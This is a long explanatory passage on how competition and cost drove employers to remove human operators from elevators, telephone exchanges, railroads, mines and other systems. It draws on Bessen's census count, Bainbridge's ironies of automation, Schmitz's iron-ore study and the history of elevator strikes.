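# How competition removed human operators from automated systems: elevators, telephone exchanges, airliners, trains, plants, mines, lending and customer service

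## What counts as removing a human operator

An operator is a person whose job is to run a machine or system, or to make decisions for it, while it works. Elevator operators drove the cars in office buildings, switchboard operators connected telephone calls by hand, and loan officers decided who could borrow. Over about a century, employers in these trades and several others brought in equipment that could do the work without an operator, and then, often decades later, stopped filling the post. The subject has come up again with artificial intelligence, as companies that began with AI assistants now also use AI agents. An assistant answers or proposes, and a person approves or carries out each step. An agent uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval along the way.

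Much of the confusion about this history comes from the word "replace", which covers at least four different events. Evidence that one of them happened is often poor evidence that another did.

### Tasks, posts, crews and occupations

Automating a task means giving a machine one piece of an operator's work. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft's heading while the pilot stays in the seat. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen uses the term both for a machine that does a whole task and for one that only cuts the time a person spends on it, and neither use implies that the operator has been removed.

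Leaving a post unstaffed goes further, because the system then runs in normal service with nobody in that post. The term "operator removal" is best reserved for this event. It excludes demonstrations with engineers standing by and machines that run themselves while an employee sits beside them. Removal in this sense is local, so a city can run one metro line without drivers and keep a driver on every train of another. The driverless line still employs mechanics and control-room staff, who perform the residual role, which is handling the faults, exceptions and complaints that remain once the main task is automatic.

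When several people run a machine together, an employer can remove some of them and keep the rest. Airlines reduced the flight-deck crew to two pilots, which eliminated the flight engineer's job but left people flying the plane. Anyone claiming that a crew was automated therefore needs to specify how many operators remain, since the reductions can stop at any number above zero.

An occupation ends when hardly anyone in an economy still holds the job. Automation can cause this, but so can customers losing interest in the service or a new product making it pointless.

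### One occupation out of 271

Automation has very rarely ended an occupation outright, judging by Bessen's paper. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, many had disappeared by 2010, but Bessen held automation largely responsible for the loss of only one, the elevator operator. Press accounts such as Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* give the number of 1950 occupations as 270, but the paper has 271.

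Counting the lost occupations took some judgement because the Census Bureau revises its categories and folds occupations that become too small into broader ones, so a title can disappear while people still do the job. Bessen started from an existing mapping of the 1950 categories onto later ones and checked every occupation that had been renamed or merged into a larger one. He then sorted the real disappearances by cause. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for boardinghouses fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Elevator operators disappeared even though people kept riding elevators, because the machine could provide the same service without them.

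Bessen gives examples of these causes but no totals. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* gives second-hand totals of 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to obsolescence. If these are right, about 38 of the roughly 270 occupations disappeared in sixty years, including the one in the title, and the other six in seven survived in some form.

Employers removed operators more than once, but Bessen's count measures only the end of whole occupations, and census categories are broad. The way telephone exchanges worked changed completely, yet telephone operator does not count as a lost occupation because some operators, though far fewer, remained in 2010. The 1950 census also put airplane pilots and navigators in a single category, so airlines could dispense with every navigator without the category disappearing. The count therefore captures almost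 none of the unstaffed posts and smaller crews that make up most of the history of operator removal.

Bessen's definition of automation is also awkward because it excludes self-service. He reasons that an airline ticket kiosk moves work from the agent to the traveller without necessarily reducing it. That is reasonable for kiosks, but an elevator passenger who presses the button for the ninth floor also does a small part of the old operator's job, as does a telephone subscriber who dials a number. Even in elevators, the one case Bessen credits to automation, passengers took over a little of the work, though the machine did most of it.

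Automating all of a job affects employment very differently from automating most of it. Employment is *a* × *Q*, where *a* is the labour needed for one unit of output and *Q* is the quantity sold. Bessen reports that nineteenth-century machinery automated 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, which reduced *a* to 0.02 of its old value. Producing fifty times as much cloth would then employ as many weavers as before. Cheaper cloth raised demand so much that the number of weaving jobs rose. If machines had also done the last 2%, *a* would have been zero, and there would have been no weaving jobs however much cloth was sold.

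Bank tellers followed the weavers' pattern for a while. Cash machines took over much of their cash handling, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Bessen found that full-time-equivalent teller employment grew 2% a year after 2000, in data that end around 2013. Barcode scanners cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19%, and the number of cashiers grew. But when desktop publishing let designers lay out and revise pages themselves, typesetters' employment fell and graphic designers' rose.

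Forecasters have confused partial with complete automation before. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning researchers, judged 37 occupations fully automatable with existing technology, including accountants, couriers and bank loan officers. Bessen reported that none of them had been completely automated three years later. He wrote that either the judgements were wrong or large economic or technical obstacles kept employers from using machines to their full capability. He also thought it unlikely that more than a few occupations would be completely automated in the near future. That forecast deserves less weight than his count because he made it in 2016, when AI systems were much weaker than today's.

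### The person who stays

When a machine takes over the main task and a person remains to oversee it, engineers call the arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired a workshop on it for the US National Research Council in 1983. Under the strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means the computer repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with the goal and moves a valve or motor to reduce the difference, without human intervention. A looser definition also includes computers that process data for display and turn an operator's broad command into detailed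 actions without immediate feedback. For example, the operator of an undersea robot arm can store a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with one button, and take back control of the arm by pulling on a control stick.

In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. One person may supervise one machine or many, and the number of machines is called the supervisory span. How much the person leaves to the machine also varies. A Taylor & Francis reference text credits Sheridan and his colleague Verplank with a ten-level scale, published in 1978, that runs from fully manual work to full automation.

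Sheridan also wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". He was talking about whole systems, where the claim is much stronger because people still set the goals, repair the equipment and deal with what nobody foresaw. The claim is false for individual posts. Automation replaced elevator operators, for example, although building owners still pay mechanics to repair the elevators.

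The supervisor's job can be worse than the operator's job it replaced. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them by automating every task he or she can work out how to automate. The operator is left with the other tasks, which are often an assortment of hard cases that nobody designed as a job.

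Usually the operator has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. In studies Bainbridge drew on, experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while beginners made the output swing back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring an automatic plant may be a beginner again. That operator must then take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator's knowledge of how the plant behaves and sense of its present condition fade too. That sense takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire it, and in an emergency there may not be that much time.

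Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some plants make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The difficulty is deeper where the employer installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, since no person can then check its decisions as it makes them. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

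Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or train on a simulator, though she conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

Bainbridge argued from laboratory findings and industrial experience. She gave no accident rates, so her paper does not show how often the problems she described lead to harm. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (2012) extends her argument, concluding that heavier dependence on technology increases the need for skilled, well-practised people as a last defence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the argument to the safety profession, which tends to treat variation in human performance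 as a fault to suppress, although its own training courses, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt.

Bainbridge wrote that where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the straightforward answer is for the machine to shut itself down. Nobody then needs to be ready to take over in a hurry. An elevator can stop and hold its passengers until a mechanic arrives, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something must stabilise it. The ironies she describes therefore matter most in systems where the employer keeps a person as a backup, while an employer who can make stopping safe can choose to leave the post empty.

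### Dates and cases

Three dates are useful for measuring how long removal took. The first is the start of commercial service without an operator, when a system first serves paying customers or does real production with nobody in the post. The second is the start of mass removal, when employers in general, not just one or two pioneers, begin to eliminate the post. The third is near-completion, when the post has become rare. The removal lag is the number of years from the first date to the third. The date of invention is less useful because a machine can work for years before any business relies on it.

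That lag has two parts, before and after mass removal begins, which can have quite different causes. A long wait beforehand points to an obstacle such as cost, law or public distrust, while a long period afterward may mean only that equipment lasts for decades and owners replace it one installation at a time. All the dates are approximate, and the date of near-completion depends especially on the threshold chosen. Some industries have not reached near-completion. Most trains still have drivers, so the lag for trains can only be given as a minimum, which grows every year.

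Eight cases supply the evidence. Their employers range from competing firms to a telephone monopoly and city transit authorities.

| Case | Post removed | Kind of employer |
|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Operator in the car | Competitive firms (building owners) |
| Telephone exchanges | Switchboard operator | Regulated monopoly in the US; public body in many other countries |
| Airliners | Radio operator, navigator, flight engineer | Mostly competitive firms, under safety regulators |
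| Driverless trains | Driver, and sometimes the attendant | Mostly public bodies |
| Factories and process plants | Machine tender, plant-floor operator | Mostly competitive firms |
| Mine haul trucks | Driver in the cab | Competitive firms |
| Credit decisions | Loan officer or underwriter, as decision-maker | Competitive firms, under financial regulators |
| Customer service | Agent who takes the first contact | Mostly competitive firms |

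Telephones and trains are exceptions. A telephone monopoly and a transit authority face little or no competition for customers, but both removed operators, presumably to save money.

Automation went far in all eight cases, which biases any conclusion about how quickly employers remove operators. Suppose machines could take over ten different jobs, and employers removed the operators from two of them after forty years but still had people in the other eight after sixty. Someone who studied only the two would report a typical lag of forty years, when the true typical lag is over sixty and the typical job might never lose its operator. The same selection makes it impossible to tell from these cases how often employers remove operators once a machine can do the job. It also makes it hard to judge how much competition contributed, because the comparison leaves out competitive industries that kept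 their operators, such as weavers and supermarket cashiers. Machines took over much of their work, but employers hired more of them for decades afterwards.

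## How competition makes employers remove operators

An employer saves money by removing an operator when the wages it stops paying exceed the cost of running without one. Over a year, the condition is:

*W* > *K* + *S* + *F*

*W* is the full cost of employing people to fill the post. *K* is the yearly cost of the equipment, including maintenance and interest, and *S* is the cost of the people who still supervise it. *F* is the expected extra loss from failures, calculated as the number of additional failures a year with nobody at the post times the average cost of each. *F* is negative if the operator caused more damage than they prevented.

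### A worked example

A hypothetical plant runs a machine round the clock with one operator at the controls. Each operator works 40 of the week's 168 hours, so the plant needs 4.2 people to fill the post, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. At $60,000 each, the post costs $252,000 a year.

| Cost of running without the operator | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment (*K*) | $110,000 | Purchase spread over its life, plus maintenance and interest |
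| Supervision (*S*) | $56,000 | One-sixth of a control-room post, which takes 4.2 people at $80,000 each |
| Extra failures (*F*) | $40,000 | An added 2% chance each year of a $2 million accident |
| Total | $206,000 | |

The plant therefore saves $46,000 a year by leaving the post empty. If the machine ran only 40 hours a week, the post would cost $60,000, which is less than the equipment alone. All else being equal, posts that need someone day and night are the first worth automating.

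The failure estimate is the least reliable of the three. The saving disappears if the added accident risk is 4.3% a year instead of 2%. The plant's managers could hardly tell from experience which risk they faced, because ten years of operation would produce, on average, less than half an extra accident at either rate.

### Adding a rival

Suppose two identical plants each sell 100,000 tons a year at $12 a ton. The operator's post costs $2.52 a ton and everything else costs $9.20, so each plant makes 28 cents a ton, or $28,000 a year. The first plant removes its operator, which lowers its costs by 46 cents a ton, and then cuts its price to $11.60 to attract the other plant's customers. Even if it gains no customers, it makes $34,000 a year.

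The second plant has to match the price or lose sales. If it matches, it loses 12 cents a ton, or $12,000 a year. Its operators cost the same and are as useful as before, but the plant can no longer afford them. If it removes them too, it makes $34,000, the same as the first plant. Most of the saving goes to the customers, who pay 40 cents a ton less.

A plant with no rivals would also have gained $46,000 a year by removing its operator, but its managers could have kept the operator because of loyalty, habit or fear of a strike and still made a profit. Competition makes that choice much more expensive, so it matters most where employers have been keeping people they could already do without.

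The argument fails if customers will pay for the person. A hotel can keep a doorman as long as guests pay enough extra to stay there, even if competing hotels drop theirs. The argument also fails if a law or an industry-wide agreement requires every firm to keep the post, because then no firm can undercut the others by dropping it, and customers pay the wage through the price. This protects the post only from competitors the rule covers, which may not include foreign producers or a different technology that does the same job.

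Finally, if *F* is large enough, a firm that removes its operator has higher costs than one that doesn't, provided it bears those costs itself and soon enough to matter. When accidents are rare, or mostly hurt other people, a careless firm can undercut a careful one for years, so competition can eliminate an operator who was worth the wage.

### Iron ore mines in the 1980s

James Schmitz's *What Determines Productivity* (2005) is a well-known study of how competition affected staffing at iron ore mines in the United States and Canada. For nearly a century, only mines near the Great Lakes supplied the region's steel mills, because ore from elsewhere cost too much to ship. Ore often sold for as little as $10 a ton at the mine, while ocean freight from Brazil to Chicago was $24.35 a ton in 1994, compared with $6.50 to Europe.

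In the early 1980s, steel production around the Atlantic collapsed and the price of ore in Europe fell. Chicago became an attractive market for Brazilian producers, and importers offered their ore there for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota's. The local mines had almost no influence over these changes, so the episode is close to an experiment in which an industry suddenly faces a new competitor.

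Output per hour of work changed little during the 1970s, then doubled within a few years in both countries. By 1987, Minnesota's mines that made pellets, a processed form of ore, were producing about 120% more per hour of work than in 1980.

Schmitz found that the usual explanations each accounted for little of the productivity gain. Closing the least productive mines never contributed more than 7% of the gain in Minnesota. Most of the surviving mines ended the decade producing at least as much as before, so they hadn't just retreated to their best deposits. There was no major new technology, and investment was at record lows. In Canada, hours worked fell 46% between 1981 and 1990, or 43% after adjusting for workers' age and education, so the average worker had become only slightly more skilled.

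That left work practices. Before the crisis, machine operators weren't allowed to replace a fuse or tighten a bolt on their own machines. They had to wait for repair staff, who were divided into almost 30 job classifications and could do only the repairs assigned to their own. After the crisis, operators did simple repairs themselves. Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, estimated that it could cut two repair jobs for every five operators it allowed to do this. Repair staff's share of its working hours fell from 50–55% to about 28%, and repair jobs made up well over three-quarters of the jobs it cut.

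Schmitz attributes "most" of the productivity gain to changes like these but doesn't give a percentage, which would be hard to calculate because many of the changes were informal and left no record. A comparison with Brazil gives his conclusion some support. Brazil's mines faced little competitive pressure in the 1980s, and their productivity didn't improve, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Mining for Missing Links*.

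The study is limited as evidence about operator removal in two ways. First, the mines lost customers at the same time as they gained a rival. In an earlier draft, *What Determines Labor Productivity* (2001), Schmitz put the fall in US and Canadian steel output at 43% between 1979 and 1982, so the mines would have been in serious trouble even without Brazilian competition. More importantly, no machine replaced the repair staff. The machine operators stayed and took over part of the repair work. The study therefore shows employers cutting jobs they could have cut years earlier, which is only part of what happens when a firm automates.

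It also doesn't explain why the mines didn't drop wasteful rules sooner, since those rules cost a monopolist money too. In the draft, Schmitz suggested that local governments would have taxed any visible profits, so the people running the mines took part of their gains as easier work. By 2005 he considered that kind of explanation "vastly incomplete", because the rules left expensive machinery idle as well as people. He proposed instead that managers and workers might have disagreed about how to divide the savings or not trusted each other to keep a bargain. In *Mining Surplus*, Jeremy Greenwood and David Weiss (2013) modeled the case formally, starting from an industry where owners and unions share the surplus that weak competition allows.

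### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal into the firebox while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no firebox, but under a 1937 national agreement, US railroads still put a fireman on most of them. By 1960 diesels had almost completely replaced steam. *Employment and Changing Occupational Patterns in the Railroad Industry*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics study by Bernard Yabroff and William Kelley, gives the number of firemen and engineers over this period.

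| Type of service | Firemen, 1947 | Firemen, 1960 | Change in firemen | Change in engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road freight | 30,410 | 16,471 | −46% | −44% |
| Road passenger | 8,663 | 4,325 | −50% | −49% |
| Yard | 21,374 | 17,969 | −16% | −21% |

More than a third of the firemen's jobs disappeared in thirteen years because the railroads were running fewer and longer trains. Engineers' jobs fell at nearly the same rate. In 1960 the railroads still employed about 38,800 firemen and 36,200 engineers, at least one fireman for every engineer, so they had not yet removed the fireman's post.

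The railroads' share of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles, fell from 65% in 1947 to 44% in 1960 as competition from trucks and pipelines grew. The agreement on firemen covered the railroads but not the truckers, so it couldn't protect firemen's jobs as a rule covering every competitor might have. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported that managers claimed firemen and other unnecessary workers cost the railroads $600 million a year, and that the industry could not survive if it kept paying them.

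In November 1959 the railroads proposed a complete revision of their work rules. The following summer, the railroads and the unions agreed to a fifteen-member Presidential Railroad Commission, which reported in February 1962. It found that firemen were necessary for safety in freight and yard service only in rare situations, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). TIME's *Public Policy An End to Featherbedding* reported that the commission wanted to eliminate 40,000 firemen and other workers. The commission's railroad members accepted the report reluctantly and its union members dissented, according to a presidential emergency board's 1963 *PEB 154 Report*.

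The report wasn't binding, and more negotiations failed. The firemen's union represented only about 27,800 of the large railroads' 670,000 employees (*PEB 164 Report*), but together the operating unions could stop trains across the country. On 28 August 1963, Congress passed a law that sent the dispute over firemen to binding arbitration. A later emergency board wrote in the *PEB 177 Report* that Congress had never before required arbitration by law to prevent a national rail strike.

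The arbitrators issued their award on 26 November 1963. They ruled, with both union members dissenting, that the railroads could eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs, The Harvard Crimson reported. The award covered freight and yard service. Before running a yard engine without a fireman, a railroad had to install a dead-man control, which stops the locomotive if the engineer becomes incapacitated. In terms of the cost condition, the railroads had to spend a little more on *K* to keep *F* down.

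The arbitrators sent the question of how many other crew members a train needed back to the individual railroads. The rest of the work-rules dispute led to a strike on the Illinois Central in April 1964 and the threat of a national one, before the two sides signed a settlement that June (National Mediation Board, 1964). The railroads and the union continued to dispute the firemen's jobs in court and in bargaining until 1972, when they agreed to phase out the post in freight and yard work as firemen retired or became engineers.

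Competition gave the railroads a strong reason to remove firemen, but doing so took an act of Congress and about 35 years, from the 1937 agreement to the final settlement. The mines changed their rules within a few years, probably in part because miners could see the danger to their own jobs much more easily. A quarter of Minnesota's mines were mothballed and the rest had closed temporarily. The railroads lost traffic gradually, and hardly any railroad worker had reason to think that keeping firemen would shut down the whole line.

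Schmitz also thinks the severity of the threat matters, but one of his arguments for this is circular. He notes that the largest US railroads barely loosened their work rules after deregulation in the 1980s, and infers that competition can't have increased much. If unchanged rules count as proof of weak competition, no industry could be a counterexample. He needs a separate measure of competition, such as the price of Brazilian ore in Chicago.

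### Other industries, and employers without rivals

Wider evidence also mostly links competition to higher productivity. Thomas Holmes and Schmitz (2010), in *Competition and Productivity*, reviewed studies of individual industries, including railroads, and found that productivity tended to rise when competition increased. Their earlier *Competition at Work* found that monopolies in US water transport had adopted inefficient technologies, and that competition from railroads made this less common. *Competition and productivity growth*, a study of the US telephone industry, found that efficiency improved markedly faster in AT&T's long-distance business, which faced growing competition, than in eight local monopolies. *Productivity and competition*, a report by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, is more cautious, concluding that increases in competition are "often associated" with increases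 in productivity.

All of this evidence about operators is indirect. A firm can raise productivity without removing any operators by buying better machines, wasting less material or running its equipment for more of the day.

Employers without rivals have also removed operators, including the Bell System, which had a telephone monopoly, and publicly owned metros. They still have to work within a budget, and they may also struggle to recruit enough people or want a more reliable service.

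A change of owner is sometimes enough to end restrictive work practices. The Australian iron ore industry was not in crisis in 1986, when new owners took over the Robe River mine, replaced its senior managers and abruptly ended such practices there. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for short periods, but the new managers won on most points within months. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled, according to Schmitz. No other Australian mine did the same for many years.

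## Elevators: passenger acceptance, strikes and automatic dispatch

Elevator operators in the early twentieth century drove the cars by hand. One surviving car described by the Museum of American Heritage has a hand controller for speed and direction, a panel that showed where people were waiting, and a floor control that had to be pressed before the doors would open. Operators had to slow down at the right moment to stop level with the landing. They also chose which waiting passengers to pick up, passed people by when the car was full, and kept order at the doors. In tall buildings another employee, the starter or dispatcher, coordinated the cars. At New York's Woolworth Building a dispatcher tracked every car on a board of lamps, according to the web page *gearless traction elevator*.

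Engineers automated these jobs one at a time, over roughly sixty years.

| Task | What took it over | When |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to a chosen floor | Push buttons and floor controllers | 1890s |
| Stopping level at high speed | Micro-levelling | Early 1920s |
| Choosing stops for several passengers | Signal control and collective control | About 1925 |
| Opening and closing the doors | Automatic doors | 1948 |
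| Coordinating a group of cars | Group dispatch | About 1950 |
| Keeping order at the doors | Recorded voices, warning lights, doors that reverse | 1950s |

### One call at a time

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with a two-button control that the Boston engineer John Clark patented in 1886. The rider had to hold the button down for the whole trip. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., designed a car with a button for each floor, which a passenger needed to press only once. As the car moved, a metal band moved a proportionally shorter distance past a row of switches representing the floors. When a cam on the band reached the switch for the chosen floor, it broke the circuit and the car stopped.

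Coyle also put a switch under the car's floor that disconnected the call buttons on the landings under a passenger's weight, so nobody outside could redirect the car during the trip. The car could therefore serve only one person or group at a time. Someone waiting on the fourth floor could not stop a half-empty car going the right way, and had to call again once it was free.

That was tolerable in a private house or a small apartment building. If each trip takes a minute, a car can make 30 trips in half an hour, which might be enough for twenty families but is far too few for 300 office workers who all arrive between 8:30 and 9:00.

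Passengers also had to open and close the doors themselves, both when they got in and when they got out. Anyone who forgot to close them after getting out could put the elevator out of service. The engineer Cyprien Mailloux's 1895 design included a notice on each landing warning that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed. The early cars could stop accurately only at fairly low speeds, which was another reason not to put them in tall buildings.

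### How collective control worked

Micro-levelling let elevators stop accurately from high speed. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, filed patents for systems that could also handle many calls at once, as Elevator World recounts. In one version, signal control, an operator still pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car, while the machinery controlled where it stopped. The other, collective control, needed no operator and was named for the way the car collected everyone travelling in the same direction.

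A trip in a ten-storey building might go like this:

1. Two people board at the first floor, close the doors and press 4 and 9. The controller stores both calls.
2. As the car climbs, someone on the sixth floor presses "up" and someone on the seventh presses "down". The controller stores these calls too, along with their directions.
3. The car stops at 4, and then at 6, because the person waiting there is also going up. It passes 7.
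4. After stopping at 9 it continues to the top floor, where a switch reverses it. The early version went all the way up even if nobody wanted the tenth floor.
5. On the way down it stops at 7, at any other floor with a "down" call, and wherever a rider has asked to get out.
6. When no calls remain, it parks at the first floor.

A one-call car would have needed four trips to serve the same people. If someone called a collective car and then walked away, the car waited a few seconds and moved on. Owners could also link several cars so that only one answered each call, and a second joined in when the first had too many calls.

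Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves. Power doors existed by the mid-1920s, and Otis fitted them to cars with operators. Gray suggests these doors may have been too crude to use safely without an operator. Otis therefore sold operatorless collective control mainly for buildings with light traffic.

Busier buildings could use dual control, in which a switch changed the car between manual and push-button running. An owner could then employ one part-time operator for the morning, noon and evening rushes and let passengers run the car themselves the rest of the day.

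The potential savings were modest. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners and managers that two apartment-house elevators running day and night generally required four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Staffing both cars around the clock would have required each of the four to work 84 hours a week, so owners may have shut one car down at night.

### Dallas in 1950 and the decline in operators

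*The Evolution of Elevators*, by Stephen Nichols of Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, at the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Apartment houses had already used operatorless elevators for decades, so Dallas was first only among large modern office buildings. A few months later, in October 1950, the California Company Building in New Orleans opened with four of the same Otis "Autotronic" cars. Automatic controls coordinated the cars, which had been the starter's job. When one car left the first floor, another left the top floor to replace it, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011).

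In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, applied for a patent in which he called operatorless elevators "not practical" in offices with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operator to a console on the ground floor, with a television camera and an intercom in each car. Others looked for ways to manage crowds automatically. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes two inventions by Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee. One was a sign that flashed "OUT" to warn people on the landing that riders were about to get off. The other was a floor of sprung panels that detected when the car was full, so that the car would skip further calls.

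The number of operators nationally was still growing in the 1940s. The Census Bureau gives these figures:

| Year | Elevator operators in the US |
|---|---|
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

Under the 1960 job categories, there were 94,000 operators in 1950, so the occupation shrank by about 18% in the 1950s and 52% in the 1960s. By 1960 manufacturers rarely installed elevators that needed an operator, so most of the 77,000 remaining operators must have been working in older buildings. In 1970, twenty years after Dallas, the occupation was still more than a third of its peak size. It had disappeared by 2010, according to Bessen's census comparison.

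New York's decline seems to have been steeper. In November 1963 the union president Thomas Shortman estimated that the number of elevator men in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, and predicted that the job would be "a thing of the past" there within a decade (Real Time 1960s, *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, 1963). His figures are hard to reconcile with the census, because they imply that New York alone lost 25,000 operators in thirteen years, while the whole country lost about 17,000 in the 1950s. They could both be right if New York accounted for most of the national decline or lost many of its operators after 1960, but his round numbers deserve less weight than the census.

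The same report shows why owners paid to convert old elevators. The Empire State Building had 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic cars, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. That implies a saving of at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 per dismissed operator. Morgan's 1927 estimate was roughly $1,000 per operator, and inflation explains some of the increase. The figures don't show whether competition played any part in the decision.

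### Did the 1945 strike cause automation?

On 24 September 1945, some 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and other workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike over pay and hours. Joshua Freeman writes in *Working Class New York* that more than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around the streets, and that the economy lost an estimated $100 million. The journalist Art Preis (1945) reported that union members had voted in May to strike, by 6,780 to 199. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, who gave the strikers favourable terms.

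In a popular version of the story, this strike ended the job of elevator operator. Gizmodo dates the switch to driverless elevators to 1945 and describes it as "effectively eliminating the position for good". It also gives the $100 million as lost taxes, while Freeman gives it as the loss to the economy.

The dates don't support the story that the strike led to automatic elevators. Collective control was already twenty years old when the strike happened, and the breakthrough for automatic elevators in large offices came five years afterward, in Dallas and New Orleans. In 1953 manufacturers named Chicago, not New York, as the leader in fully automatic office elevators. The country had more elevator operators in 1950 than in 1940, and the Empire State Building's conversion didn't start until eighteen years after the strike.

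New York's building owners had also been through strikes before. In 1936 more than 10,000 operators struck for two weeks, and 2,500 buildings took strikers back afterwards, the Otago Daily Times reported. In 1943 a walkout by only 250 operators and mechanics stopped all 195 elevators at Rockefeller Center, according to Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Walk as Strike Ties Up All Rockefeller Center Elevators* (1943). If one big strike had been enough to make owners automate, they would have started after the one in 1936.

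Elevator orders surged after the 1945 strike. An Otis company history puts 1946 orders at 42% above the previous record, set in 1929. But it attributes the surge to pent-up demand for new elevators and modernisation, which one would expect after the Depression and the war.

More plausibly, the strike may have made some owners more willing to buy automatic elevators once these were available, because it raised the cost of operators and reminded owners how easily operators could close a building. Automatic elevators would have given only partial protection against strikes, since doormen and porters could still have picketed the building. In 1945, a quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because they would not cross a picket line. Joseph Parziale's *Smashing Solidarity* (2021) argues that this kind of mutual support was central to the postwar strikes.

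### Fear and the missing machinery

Another common explanation for the delay is that passengers were afraid to ride without an operator, and there is some good evidence for this from the 1950s. In 1954 The New Yorker described the public as still "leery" of self-service elevators. It reported that most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until owners thought tenants were brave enough to push the buttons. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts that Westinghouse and Otis both sold recorded voices to reassure and instruct passengers. Westinghouse's recordings told riders to press a floor button or let go of the door, and one message began "Be calm".

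Passengers' fear, or owners' beliefs about it, therefore kept some operators in cars that no longer needed them, but it can't explain most of the delay in removing operators before 1950. People had been riding push-button elevators in houses and small apartment buildings since around the turn of the century. Those elevators answered one call at a time, so busy office buildings could not use them. Collective control removed that limit in 1925, but owners of busy buildings still lacked suitable doors and group dispatch. Few owners were building offices in those years anyway, at least in New Orleans, where the California Company Building ended a two-decade lull in office construction.

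The two explanations overlap somewhat, since passengers had reason to be wary of a heavy power door with nobody watching it. Manufacturers kept working on door safety after 1950. Otis (1960) advertised electronic doors that sensed passengers and reversed before touching them.

Unions tried to turn passengers' worries into support for keeping operators. In 1953 Martin Dwyer, president of a Chicago local with 4,000 operators and starters, appealed directly to tenants. He argued that operators, who carried badges and had some police powers, could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings, according to Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953). He also told tenants that automatic elevators wouldn't lower their rent, which would have been true only if landlords faced too little competition to have to pass on the savings.

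Manufacturers dealt with mechanical dangers better than with crime. Passengers could press a stop button, ring an alarm bell or, in some cars, talk to an engineer through a speaker or telephone. Lerch, who was selling equipment for automatic cars, claimed they were "substantially safer" because door operation and levelling no longer depended on human judgement. None of this helped much against an attacker in the same car. In 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty elevator and waited until half a dozen people were inside. Police had no figures showing that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular, but the lack of figures is weak evidence either way.

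Some newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators and had the doorman watch the screens. One doorman on East 61st Street said he had spotted a stranger in an elevator and thrown him out. The cameras let one employee watch several elevators, but the building still needed someone to remove intruders.

### Where operators survive

A few operators remain because their elevators cannot run without them. In Minneapolis, Lee Bowser drives a manual 1926 Otis car in the Young-Quinlan building three days a week and knows most of his passengers by name. Others remain for different reasons. At the Churchill Downs racecourse in Kentucky, attendants give visitors directions and discreetly check their wristbands. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that New York's transit authority has kept operators at five of its deepest subway stations, and that people protested when it announced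 plans to reassign about two dozen of them.

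## Telephone exchanges: replacing operators across a whole network

A building owner could convert one elevator without affecting anyone else's. A telephone exchange, where all the lines in a town or district met, had to pass calls to and from other exchanges. Replacing its operators therefore meant changing equipment and habits well outside the exchange.

### How a call got through

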